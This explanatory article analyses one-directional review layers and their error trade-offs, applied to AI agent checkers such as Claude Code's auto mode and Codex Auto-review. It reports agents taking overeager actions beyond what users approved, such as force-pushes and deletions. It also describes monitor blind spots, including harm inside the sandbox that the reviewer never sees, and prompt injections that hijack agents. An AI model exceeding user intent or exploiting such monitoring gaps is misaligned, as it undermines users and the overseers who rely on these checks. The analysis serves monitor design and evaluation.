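# One-directional appeal layers in AI oversight and the errors they catch

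## Two kinds of error and what a second reviewer may change

A one-directional appeal layer is a second stage of review that can change only one kind of decision. A person or system first decides whether to block something or allow it. A second reviewer then looks at some of those decisions and, depending on the rules, can only turn blocks into allows or only turn allows into blocks. Criminal courts, social media companies, cancer-screening programmes and AI developers all use such arrangements. "Appeal" here includes a defendant's petition to a higher court, a user's complaint about a deleted post, and an automatic second check that runs without anyone asking for it.

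The direction matters because a screening system can go wrong in two ways, and a one-way reviewer can repair only one of them.

### The four outcomes

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a computer, for example by running commands or deleting files. Some developers put a checker, usually another model, between the agent and the machine to allow or block each risky action before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such checker, for the company's programming agent Claude Code. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

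In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a software project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

If the checker stops that command, it has made a right block. If it lets the command through, the result is a missed harm, or false negative. If the user had instead named those server branches and asked the agent to delete them, the same command would be harmless. Letting it run would then be a right allow, and stopping it would be a wrong block, or false positive.

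The two errors are rarely equally harmful. In Claude Code, a wrong block usually leads to one retry, because the agent looks for another way to do the job, whereas a branch deleted after a wrong approval may be impossible to recover.

Other fields have the same four outcomes under different names. A jury makes a wrong block when it convicts an innocent defendant and misses a harm when it acquits a guilty one. Moderators make a wrong block when they delete a harmless post. In breast screening, the counterpart of a block is a recall, when the clinic calls a woman back for more tests. Recalling a healthy woman is a wrong block, and sending home a woman with cancer is a missed harm.

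### Counting the errors

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and a checker rules on all 1,000. The numbers are invented, but the proportions are plausible enough to show how the measures work.

| | Checker blocks | Checker allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 16 right blocks | 4 missed harms | 20 |
| Harmless actions | 49 wrong blocks | 931 right allows | 980 |
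| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that the checker blocks, here 49 of 980, or 5%. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful items that the checker allows, here 4 of 20, or 20%.

In this table 49 of the 65 blocks are wrong, about three quarters, even though the FPR is only 5%. The FPR is the share of harmless actions that are blocked, not the share of blocks that are wrong, and there are so many harmless actions that 5% of them outnumber the 16 correct blocks. If the base rate rose to 20% and the checker stayed the same, it would make 160 correct blocks and 40 wrong ones, so only a fifth of its blocks would be mistakes. Someone reviewing blocks will therefore see a very different mix of cases depending on the base rate, even when the first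 checker is equally good.

Real base rates can be lower than 2%. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened in a study of the German breast-screening programme. That figure covers only the cancers that screening found, so the true rate must be somewhat higher.

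The FNR is hard to measure because someone has to know which items were harmful, including the ones that were missed, and a missed harm often leaves no record. Anthropic had 10,000 real tool calls for estimating its checker's FPR, but only 52 real examples of an agent overstepping what its user wanted. Collecting each example means waiting for an agent to try something dangerous in a real session, then capturing and labelling it.

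### Clear-only, flag-only and symmetric review

Now add a second reviewer to the table. The three possible designs differ in which column the reviewer may alter.

| Kind of review | What it may change | Error it can repair | Error it can create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-only | A block into an allow | Wrong blocks | Missed harms |
| Flag-only | An allow into a block or an alarm | Missed harms | Wrong blocks |
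| Symmetric | Either | Both | Both |

A clear-only reviewer handles only the 65 blocked actions, so it cannot correct the 4 harmful actions that were missed. At best, it releases all 49 harmless actions and keeps the 16 harmful ones blocked. At worst, it also releases the 16 harmful ones, which raises the number of missed harms from 4 to 20.

A flag-only reviewer checks the 935 allowed actions. At best, it catches all 4 missed harms and leaves the 49 wrong blocks unchanged. But it could also wrongly block any of the 931 harmless actions that were allowed.

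Clear-only review can never raise the FPR or lower the FNR, and flag-only review can never raise the FNR or lower the FPR, however good or bad the reviewer is. If a clear-only reviewer flips a coin over each block, wrong blocks fall on average from 49 to about 25, while missed harms rise from 4 to 12. Total errors fall from 53 to about 37, but the system now lets through 60% of the harmful actions, which is a good reason to distrust any single "accuracy" figure for a second reviewer.

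The guarantee assumes that the first checker's decisions are fixed. If the people who run that checker make it stricter because a reviewer now follows it, the table changes. Anthropic did this on purpose in auto mode, where a quick first pass has instructions to err toward blocking and a slower second pass can release what the first one stopped.

Lifting blocks creates missed harms in practice. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) examined the records of 50,000 women from two British screening centres, with AI software in place of the second human reader. When the two readers disagreed, the case went to arbitration, where a further reader or panel decides. Arbitration overruled many of the software's mistaken recalls, but also some correct ones, in women whose cancers were found only between screenings or at the next round. Unlike clear-only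 review, arbitration can settle a disagreement either way, but it runs the same risk whenever it cancels a recall.

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, modelled organisations in which two fallible managers choose among good and bad projects. In a polyarchy, either manager can accept a project, so the second reviews what the first rejected. In a hierarchy, both must approve, so the second reviews what the first accepted. If "accept" means "allow" and "good" means "harmless", a polyarchy is clear-only review and a hierarchy is flag-only review. When the managers are equally able, the polyarchy accepts more bad projects and the hierarchy rejects more good ones.

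Sah and Stiglitz also compare the designs by supposing that both managers judge every project at the same moment. The choice of design then matters only when the managers disagree. A one-way layer settles every disagreement in the same direction. Clear-only review allows the case, and flag-only review blocks it. Symmetric review has no such built-in rule. If the second reviewer re-examines every case and always prevails, the first decision has no effect unless the second reviewer treats it as evidence.

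Each kind of one-way review has working examples:

- **Courts.** A convicted defendant in the United States can appeal, but a jury's acquittal is final, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *McElrath v. Georgia* (2024) upheld that rule even for an acquittal that seemed to contradict the same jury's other verdicts.
- **Content moderation.** Until April 2021 users could appeal to the Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook's moderation decisions, only when the company had taken down their own content, as the Associated Press' *Facebook users can appeal harmful content to oversight board* (2021) recounts; since then they have also been able to ask for the removal of other people's posts.
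- **Medicine.** The "safety net" in the German screening study alerts a radiologist only after he or she has read a suspicious scan as normal, which makes it flag-only.
- **AI monitoring.** OpenAI runs a monitor over its internal coding agents' finished sessions and alerts staff to suspect ones, IT Brief Australia reported, and this too is flag-only.

Few of these are purely one-directional. For instance, a federal statute reproduced by FindLaw lets American prosecutors appeal some rulings by judges, such as an order dismissing an indictment, unless the constitutional ban on trying a person twice for the same offense prevents it.

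### What reaches the reviewer, what it may change, and when

A review layer has three separate properties: which cases reach the reviewer, which verdicts the reviewer may change, and whether the review comes before or after the event. People often conflate them by describing what the layer "looks at".

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, shows how much the first two can differ. Codex works inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer where it can edit certain files and run local commands. The sandbox blocks any action that would reach outside it, such as connecting to the internet, until someone approves it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that can give this approval in the user's place. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and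 ran without review. The other 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and refused 7.

Review of the sandbox's stops is clear-only: an approval lifts the stop and a refusal leaves it in place. But the reviewing agent cannot catch harm among the 9,280 actions because they never reach it, so giving it the power to block any action would not help. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this gap, warning that a model hiding its intentions could act within the sandbox, where the reviewer would not see it.

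The snapshot also shows how an overturn rate can be misread. The overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the second reviewer changes, and here it is 713 out of 720, or 99%. Most actions were never stopped, and the sandbox stops whole categories of action without judging whether a particular one is harmful, so this figure does not mean that the sandbox is wrong 99% of the time. Some of the 713 approvals may also have been mistakes, which the overturn rate does not measure.

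A Scottish screening service tried something close to the reverse, using AI software that checked every case but could challenge only one kind of decision. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), the software processed the scans of all 10,889 women, while doctors read them in the usual way without its results. The service released those results only for the 1,345 women whom the software favoured recalling and the doctors had decided not to recall. Human readers then reviewed those scans again. If the software found nothing suspicious in the scans of a woman the doctors had recalled, that finding could not cancel the recall.

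So we can infer little about which way a reviewer can change decisions from the number of cases it examines. A reviewer may also be able to change decisions in both directions even if people can complain about only one kind. When Facebook's users could appeal only removals, the company could already refer cases to the Oversight Board itself, so the restriction applied only to the cases users could bring.

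Timing also affects how much harm a review can prevent. Claude Code's checker reviews an action before it runs, so blocking a harmful action prevents the harm. OpenAI's monitor reviews a session within 30 minutes after it ends. By then any harmful command has already run, and an alert can only prompt people to investigate and perhaps limit the damage. Clearing someone late also leaves harm that can't be undone, since a prisoner freed on appeal can't get back the years already served.

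A single system can mix these arrangements. When Claude Code hands part of a job to a subagent, a second agent that works under the first, the checker examines the assignment and can refuse it. When the subagent finishes, the checker reviews everything the subagent did, in case hostile text in a file or web page hijacked it. If the checker flags a problem at this stage, the main agent still receives the results, with a warning attached.

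## How error rates combine under one-way and two-way review

How much a second reviewer helps depends on how often each reviewer errs and on whose verdict prevails when they disagree. The first reviewer has FPR a₁ and FNR b₁, and the second has FPR a₂ and FNR b₂. The formulas below assume that the two err independently, meaning the second reviewer is equally likely to misjudge a harmless case whether or not the first misjudged it, and the same holds for harmful cases. Real reviewers often share some of their mistakes, so the results are only a baseline.

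### The formulas

Under clear-only review, a harmless case stays blocked only if both reviewers block it. The first does so with probability a₁ and the second with probability a₂, so:

FPR = a₁a₂

A harmful case can get through in two ways. The first reviewer may allow it, with probability b₁. Or the first reviewer may block it, with probability 1 − b₁, and the second may then mistakenly release it, with probability b₂. Adding the two gives:

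FNR = b₁ + (1 − b₁)b₂

Flag-only review is the mirror image. A harmless case escapes only if both reviewers allow it, and a harmful case gets through only if both miss it:

FPR = a₁ + (1 − a₁)a₂

FNR = b₁b₂

A one-way appeal layer multiplies the initial review's and the appeal's rates for one type of error and roughly adds their rates for the other. If every rate is 10%, the first combined rate falls to 1% and the second rises to 19%.

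Medical statisticians call these rules "believe the negative" (rule-out) and "believe the positive" (rule-in). *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies them to AI software that reads a mammogram before a radiologist does. In rule-out, the software dismisses the scans it finds unsuspicious and the radiologist judges only the rest, which makes the radiologist a clear-only reviewer. In rule-in, the software's positives stand and the radiologist can only add to them.

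Setting the software's threshold limits how far the radiologist can change the combined error rates. In one modelled example, the software has a false positive rate (FPR) of 55% when used for rule-out, so the combined FPR cannot exceed 55%, however often the radiologist calls cases positive. When used for rule-in, the software has an FPR of 5%, so the combined FPR cannot fall below 5%, however rarely the radiologist calls cases positive.

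The error rates under symmetric review depend on how the system uses the first verdict. If the second reviewer reads every case and its verdict replaces the first one, the system's error rates are the second reviewer's own, a₂ and b₂. Symmetric review therefore helps only if the second reviewer is better than the first or if the system combines the two verdicts.

Arbitration combines them. Let a₃ and b₃ be the error rates of the third reviewer, who settles disagreements. A harmless case ends up blocked if both reviewers block it, or if exactly one does and the third reviewer agrees with the block:

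FPR = a₁a₂ + [a₁(1 − a₂) + (1 − a₁)a₂]a₃

The false negative rate has the same form, with b in place of a. This procedure is a majority vote among three reviewers, except that the third doesn't need to read cases on which the first two agree, since a third vote couldn't change the outcome.

### An example with 10,000 cases

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases, 100 of them harmful. The first reviewer wrongly blocks 10% of harmless cases and misses 10% of harmful ones. The second reviewer, and the third if there is one, wrongly blocks 5% of harmless cases and misses 20% of harmful ones.

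| Design | FPR | FNR | Wrong blocks | Missed harms | Extra readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer alone | 10% | 10% | 990 | 10 | 0 |
| Clear-only | 0.5% | 28% | about 50 | 28 | 1,080 |
| Flag-only | 14.5% | 2% | about 1,436 | 2 | 8,920 |
| Replacement | 5% | 20% | 495 | 20 | 10,000 |
| Arbitration | 1.2% | 7.2% | about 119 | about 7 | 10,000 second, about 1,412 third |

Clear-only review removes 95% of the wrong blocks with about a tenth of the reading that the symmetric designs need, but it also releases 18 of the 90 harmful cases the first reviewer caught. Flag-only review catches 8 of the 10 harmful cases the first reviewer missed, but it adds about 446 wrong blocks, or about 56 for every harmful case it catches. The second reviewer is equally skilled in both designs. Flag-only review adds this many wrong blocks because the second reviewer checks 8,910 harmless cases that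 were correctly allowed and wrongly blocks about 5% of them.

Replacement halves the wrong blocks and doubles the missed harms, which may or may not be an improvement. Arbitration is the only design in the table that makes fewer errors of both kinds than the first reviewer. It still makes more wrong blocks than clear-only review and misses more harm than flag-only review. It also needs a third reviewer and more than ten times as much extra reading as clear-only review.

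Changing the order of the reviewers in a one-way design doesn't affect the final error rates, because a₁a₂ equals a₂a₁, but it does change the workload. If the reviewer with the 5% FPR went first, it would block 575 cases instead of 1,080, so a clear-only second reviewer would have about half as many to read. A flag-only second reviewer would have slightly more, 9,425 instead of 8,920.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

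Much of this analysis comes from economics. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how an organisation's structure affects the mistakes of the people in it. It compares the same two forms as Sah and Stiglitz's shorter 1985 article, the polyarchy (clear-only review) and the hierarchy (flag-only review).

The 1985 draft of *The Architecture of Economic Systems* models two equally able evaluators who judge independently and pass on only a yes or a no. Each is better than chance but imperfect. If one evaluator accepts a given project with probability p, a polyarchy, which needs only one yes, accepts it with probability p(2 − p), and a hierarchy, which needs both, accepts it with probability p². The difference, 2p(1 − p), is the chance that the evaluators disagree. It can't be negative, so a polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones, wherever the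 line between good and bad falls.

A polyarchy earns more than a hierarchy if projects with mixed reviews are profitable on average, because it accepts them and a hierarchy rejects them. If they lose money on average, the hierarchy earns more.

Translated into the terms used here, let h be the share of cases that are harmless, W the cost of a wrong block and M the cost of a missed harm. For two equally able reviewers with error rates a and b, clear-only review beats flag-only review when:

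h × W × a(1 − a) > (1 − h) × M × b(1 − b)

When harmless and harmful cases are equally common and the two errors are equally bad, this reduces to a > b. Blocked cases need a second review if reviewers tend to block too much, and allowed cases need one if they tend to allow too much. A larger share of harmless cases favours clear-only review, and giving more weight to missed harms favours flag-only review.

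The same reasoning works for reviewers of unequal ability. In the example of 10,000 cases, the first two reviewers disagree on 1,386 harmless cases and 26 harmful ones. Allowing all the disputed cases is better than blocking them all unless a missed harm is more than about 53 times as bad as a wrong block. This calculation gives the threshold for choosing between the two designs, but it doesn't settle how much worse a missed harm is than a wrong block.

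Sah and Stiglitz thought polyarchies would usually have the advantage. In their 1984 working paper of the same title, they argued that unprofitable ideas are plentiful and profitable ones scarce. Content filters and agent monitors face the opposite mix, with far more harmless cases than harmful ones, so that judgement does not apply to them, though the formulas do. The working paper also allows the mix of projects to change as inventors shift their efforts toward whatever the organisation tends to accept. A review layer that releases more harmful items could likewise attract more of them, which the calculations above do not take into account.

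*Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012), the first large-sample test of the model, examined more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds. Passing up a stock that does well is equivalent to a wrong block, and buying one that does badly is equivalent to missing a harm. As the model predicts, funds that required more of their managers to agree before buying bought fewer stocks, passed up more good ones and bought fewer bad ones. The direction of the effect therefore holds even though fund managers talk to one another and differ in skill, but the study does not show that the model's exact formulas hold too.

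### Confirmation and screening in AI monitors

In AI monitoring, the same two designs are called confirmation (AND) and screening (OR). Confirmation raises an alarm only if both monitors do, and screening raises one if either does.

*ReAP* (2026) gives results for both rules on the same robot runs. Two monitors, a failure detector and a failure predictor, watched 150 attempts by a robot-control model called OpenVLA, 75 of which failed. The predictor alone caught 58 failures and raised 13 false alarms. The detector alone caught 45 and raised 14. Flagging a run when either monitor raised an alarm caught 62 failures with 21 false alarms, while requiring an alarm from both caught 41 with 6 false alarms.

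These counts allow a rough check on the independence assumption. If the monitors had erred independently, both would have raised a false alarm on about 2 of the successful runs and missed about 7 of the failures. The actual numbers were 6 and 13, so each rule reduced its target error by less than the formulas predict.

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested both policies on models that take an image and a text request together. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food but unsafe if the food is spoiled. The first monitor is a probe, a simple classifier that reads numbers the model has computed while processing the request. It takes about 0.2 milliseconds. The second is a safety pass, which runs the model again with instructions to consider safety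 and takes about 100 to 220 milliseconds.

Confirmation sends only the requests that the probe flags to the slower check, and screening sends only those it does not flag. If the probe costs c₁ per request and the safety pass c₂, and the probe flags a share f of all requests, the average costs are:

Confirmation: c₁ + f × c₂

Screening: c₁ + (1 − f) × c₂

These results hold whether or not the monitors err independently. They also show why the cases a monitor reads must match the rule for combining verdicts. Zhang and colleagues report that an earlier version of their own code got this wrong. When it tallied use of the safety pass, it included only flagged requests, but it counted a harmful request as caught if either monitor flagged it. It therefore credited the system with catches on requests that the safety pass would never have read.

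The measured results were disappointing for both policies. These are the figures for a small model, SmolVLM2, on a set of requests called MSSBench:

| Policy | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 40.3% | 6.7% | 0.2 ms |
| Safety pass alone | 26.0% | 3.3% | 223 ms |
| Confirmation | 16.9% | 0.0% | 63 ms |
| Screening | 23.4% | 1.1% | 202 ms |

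As expected from the formulas, confirmation removed the false alarms but also lost more than half the catches. Under screening, the share of harmful requests caught fell from 40.3% to 23.4%, although adding a monitor that can only raise alarms should never reduce it if the thresholds stay the same. The share fell because Zhang and colleagues chose new thresholds for the combined system to keep its FPR within 5% on a separate set of calibration data. Both monitors had to flag less to leave room for a second source of false alarms. On the test data the combined FPR was only 1.1%, so the thresholds were also stricter than the 5% limit required.

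Across both models and both sets of requests, screening sent more than 90% of traffic to the slow check and still caught fewer harmful requests than the better monitor did alone. Screening looked more useful in an earlier experiment with a larger model, Qwen3-VL, but 58.5% of the records in that test set reused a photograph from the training data, so the probe could recognise them. In that experiment, screening caught 92.3% of harmful MSSBench requests, compared with 88.0% for the probe, and the combined false positive rate was 4.3%. On unseen pictures, the same probe caught only 29.9%.

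### Why the first stage needs retuning

Most reviewers can be made stricter, which means fewer wrong allows but more wrong blocks. The best level of strictness for a reviewer working alone is usually wrong when a one-way layer follows it. Under clear-only review, the second layer rechecks only blocks, so the first reviewer should block more when in doubt. Anthropic's auto mode follows this logic, with a first pass that tends to block. Under flag-only review, the second layer rechecks only allows, so the first reviewer should allow more.

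The second reviewer also needs adjusting, because the first has changed the mix of cases. In the example, 1% of all cases are harmful, compared with 8.3% of those the first reviewer blocked. A clear-only reviewer should therefore require stronger evidence of harmlessness before releasing a blocked case than it would for a case picked at random. Only about 0.1% of the cases the first reviewer allowed are harmful, so a flag-only reviewer should require stronger evidence of harm before blocking one.

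Sah and Stiglitz derived the same pattern from a model in which each evaluator sees a project's true value plus random error and accepts the project if the result is above a cut-off. The best cut-off is higher for a polyarchy than for a hierarchy. They also found that two firms choosing their cut-offs separately will not generally reach the best joint result, because each ignores how its rejections worsen the mix of projects that the other sees. A company that runs both stages of review can avoid this by setting the two cut-offs together.

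Retuning can change the results a lot. Suppose the reviewers' suspicion scores for harmless and harmful cases follow two bell curves of equal width, a common textbook model. The first reviewer could then move from an FPR and FNR of 10% each to an FPR of 30% and an FNR of about 2%. With clear-only review and an unchanged second reviewer, this gives about 149 wrong blocks and 22 missed harms. Missed harms are still more than double the original 10 because the second reviewer releases a fifth of the harmful cases it sees.

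If the second reviewer also becomes stricter, with an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 5%, the system makes 594 wrong blocks and misses about 7 harms. Both figures are better than the first reviewer's original 990 and 10. Flag-only review can do about as well. It makes about 683 wrong blocks and misses 6 harms if the first reviewer is relaxed to an FPR of about 2% and an FNR of 30%, while the second keeps its FPR of 5% and FNR of 20%.

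A one-way layer can therefore reduce both kinds of error, provided that the first stage makes more of the errors that the layer can correct. In the clear-only version, the first reviewer stops 2,970 harmless cases, three times as many as before, and all of them have to wait for the second reviewer. The wait hardly matters when the second reviewer is software that answers in a few seconds, but the improvement would not be worth the delay if people had to file an appeal and wait a week.

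Retuning the evaluators can reverse which direction is better. With fixed evaluators, a larger share of good projects favours a polyarchy. But in an example by Sah and Stiglitz with adjustable cut-offs, equal stakes and errors of limited size, the hierarchy earned more whenever good projects were in the majority. Once more than two thirds of the projects are good, evaluators in both forms do best with a cut-off so low that they never reject a good one. A polyarchy then has no wrong rejections to correct, while a hierarchy still catches bad projects that one evaluator let through. This result depends on errors having a maximum size, so it doesn't support flag-only review in general. But it shows that comparing the two directions with the first stage left at its old setting can give the wrong answer.

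### Adding more layers in the same direction

If one clear-only layer removes 95% of the wrong blocks, a second would remove more of them, but it would also clear more of the correct blocks. For n independent reviewers, each with an FPR of a and an FNR of b, a chain of clear-only reviews has an FPR of aⁿ and an FNR of 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ. A chain of flag-only reviews has an FPR of 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ and an FNR of bⁿ. In both cases, as n grows, one error rate approaches zero and the other approaches 100%.

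Here is the 10,000-case example again, with the original settings and more reviewers like the second one:

| Added layers | Clear-only: wrong blocks | Clear-only: missed harms | Flag-only: wrong blocks | Flag-only: missed harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 990 | 10 |
| 1 | 50 | 28 | 1,436 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 42 | 1,859 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 54 | 2,261 | 0.1 |

The first clear-only layer frees about 52 harmless cases for every harmful one it releases. The second frees only about 3, because most of the wrong blocks have already been cleared while most of the harmful cases remain and can still be released by mistake. Adding flag-only layers also brings diminishing returns. The first adds about 56 wrong blocks for each harmful case it catches, and the second adds about 264 because fewer harmful cases are left to catch.

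Keeping the combined FPR steady means making every flag-only layer less sensitive as more are added. For a total of 5%, two equal and independent layers can have an FPR of about 2.5% each, and three about 1.7% each. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that its best single classifier detected 46 of 49 test cases, its best pair 48, and all three together 48, but warns that these counts are not adjusted for the extra false alarms. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) held the combined FPR at 1% and found that no pair flagging on either monitor's alarm beat the best single monitor, and that stacking all seven did worse.

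Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended their model to any number of evaluators. A committee of n members accepts a project if at least k of them vote for it. In a polyarchy k is 1, in a hierarchy k is n, and in arbitration k is 2 and n is 3. For the same number of evaluators, a committee with k between 1 and n accepts more projects than a hierarchy and fewer than a polyarchy.

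Majority rule is best when evaluators are equally prone to both errors and the average project would break even. If the average project is worse than that, approval should require more votes. When the two error rates are equal, the best rule also moves closer to a simple majority as evaluators become more accurate. Extreme one-way rules therefore make most sense when evaluators are inaccurate and the stakes or the mix of cases are lopsided.

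If reading took no effort, a committee could never do worse than a chain of one-way reviews, because it could always adopt the chain's rule. But every committee member reads every project, whereas a chain stops as soon as one evaluator settles the matter. The more effort each reading takes, the fewer layers are best in both polyarchies and hierarchies. A larger share of good projects justifies more layers in a polyarchy but fewer in a hierarchy.

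In their earlier article, Sah and Stiglitz pointed out that enough fallible evaluators, suitably arranged, could make perfect decisions as long as their judgements were better than random. One such arrangement is a large vote in which the share of votes needed to block a case lies between the rate at which reviewers block harmless cases and the rate at which they block harmful ones. A chain of reviews in one direction does not qualify, because one of its error rates keeps growing as reviews are added. *Fallibility in Human Organizations* (1991) notes, however, that complete reliability takes an infinite number of evaluators, at infinite cost, and that people also distort information when they pass it on.

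## Second reviewers that can only lift a block

In theory, a second reviewer that can only lift blocks removes most wrong blocks and lets some extra harm through. Testing this requires error rates with and without that reviewer, and Anthropic has published both for Claude Code's auto mode. OpenAI has published less about Codex, mainly how its reviewing agent performs on test cases. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has required extra reviews before some removals since 2013, but most of its figures cover whole platforms, so the effect of these reviews is hard to separate from that of other changes.

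### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code normally asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 93% of these requests, and Anthropic warns that people who approve so many stop paying close attention to them. Some users turn the requests off, which leaves Claude Code's actions unchecked. Auto mode, released in March 2026, gives the job of approving actions to a model.

Most actions never reach this checker. The agent can read files, search text and write plans without the checker's approval because these actions change nothing. It can also do anything the user's own "always allow" rules permit, and edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the edits with version control (software that keeps earlier copies). The checker decides whether to allow the rest, mainly shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), along with web requests,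 calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

These exemptions matter a lot in a clear-only design, because the second reviewer can't stop an action that the first stage has allowed. Many users had written broad rules for convenience, such as one that lets any Python script run. A script can do almost anything, so such a rule would let the most dangerous commands skip the checker. Claude Code therefore drops the broadest rules when auto mode starts and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to drop is bound to be incomplete.

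The checker reviews each action once or twice. In the first review, the model is instructed to "err on the side of blocking" and answers yes or no to blocking in a single token (a word or part of one), without reasoning. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the same model reviews the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and the second answer determines whether the action is blocked. Only the final instruction differs, so the system can reuse nearly all the computation from the first review.

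Both times, the checker reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision, and removes the output of tools because it may contain hostile text. When its engineers put the commentary and output back, the checker got worse at handling overeager actions, in which an agent goes further than its user would have approved. When they gave it only the commands, it had the fewest misses but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

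The engineers tested the final version on 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions, 52 overeager actions from real sessions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| Test set | Measure | First look alone | Both looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | FPR | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | FNR | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial leaks | FNR | 1.8% | 5.7% |

We can calculate from these figures how often the second look lifts wrong and right blocks. Of every 10,000 harmless actions, the first look blocks 850 and the second keeps 40 of those blocks, so it lifts about 95% of the wrong blocks. Of every 1,000 overeager actions, the first look blocks 934 and the second keeps 830 of those blocks, so it lifts 104, or about 11% of the right blocks. The share is 4% for the artificial leaks. A reviewer that flipped a coin would lift half of both the right and the wrong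 blocks, so the reasoning in the second look is clearly telling them apart.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends partly on how rare harmful actions are and on how many needless retries a user would accept to avoid one deleted database. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the harmful ones resemble the overeager set, the second review unblocks about 780 harmless actions for each harmful one. At one in 100, it unblocks about 77.

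The first look alone would have stopped harmless work too often. Claude Code hands control back to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and it ends the process if there is no user. At the first look's false positive rate of 8.5%, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach 20 refusals after about 235 checked actions on average. At the 0.4% rate with the second look added, it would take about 5,000.

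The FNR is much less certain than the FPR. The 17% figure comes from about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The estimate that the second look releases 11% of right blocks is based on only five or six actions. The sample also comes from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so it leaves out harm that nobody noticed. If people and models tend to overlook the same subtle actions, the real FNR is higher.

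Anthropic examined the misses and found that in most of them the checker had identified the danger, such as a deletion or a "force-push" that overwrites a project's shared history, but had wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes to the code), and the checker could take this as permission to force-push, even though the request doesn't mention it. In other cases the checker treated the user's approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

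A clear-only reviewer is especially prone to this mistake because it must decide whether there is a good enough reason to lift a block, and a vague instruction can look like one. The engineers tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. They recommend auto mode to people who would otherwise run the agent without any checks, but say it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully.

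Some chat safeguards have the same structure. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange, and a model that uses more compute re-examines only the exchanges the classifier flags.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent Codex in April 2026, also to spare users from constant requests for approval. Its first stage, the sandbox, is less selective than Claude Code's because it blocks every action that would cross its boundary, harmful or not.

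In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewing agent refused only 7 of the 720 that reached it. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Under manual approval, the user would have had to decide on all 720. Trębacz and colleagues estimate that interruptions fell roughly 200-fold overall.

They also tested how often the reviewing agent refuses actions that it should refuse. This share is its recall, and subtracting it from 100% gives the FNR:

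| Test | Recall | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial overeager actions | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Artificial prompt injections, three categories | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Artificial prompt injections, all categories | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% | 3.9% |

In a prompt injection, text planted in a file or web page diverts the agent from the user's task. The 99.3% recall covers only attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. Recall falls to 90.2% when the test also includes categories such as destructive deletion and data tampering. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer mostly let those cases through because it rated them as not serious enough, and researchers often agreed, so part of the gap reflects disagreement about what counts as harmful.

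The MonitoringBench figure also uses a lenient measure, which counts a whole run as caught if the reviewer would refuse any action in it. A run with several suspicious actions therefore gives the reviewer several chances to catch it.

To measure wrong blocks, the researchers tested the reviewer on requests that OpenAI's own users had approved in March 2026, and it approved 99.1% of them. If the users were always right, its false positive rate was 0.9%. But the researchers built Auto-review partly because people approve commands they don't fully understand, so some of those refusals may have been correct.

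OpenAI's false-negative rate of 9.7% on overeager actions isn't comparable with the 17% for Anthropic's auto mode, because OpenAI's cases were artificial and Anthropic's came from real sessions. Anthropic's checker missed only 5.7% of artificial cases, but those were data leaks and may have been easier to recognise.

None of these rates covers harm inside the sandbox, which the reviewer never sees. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, lists what the reviewer sees, including commands that need wider permissions, blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to new websites. If a fifth of all harmful actions stayed inside the sandbox, a reviewer that caught 90.3% of the others would catch 72% of the total. The real share is unknown, though the sandbox limits the damage that actions inside it can do.

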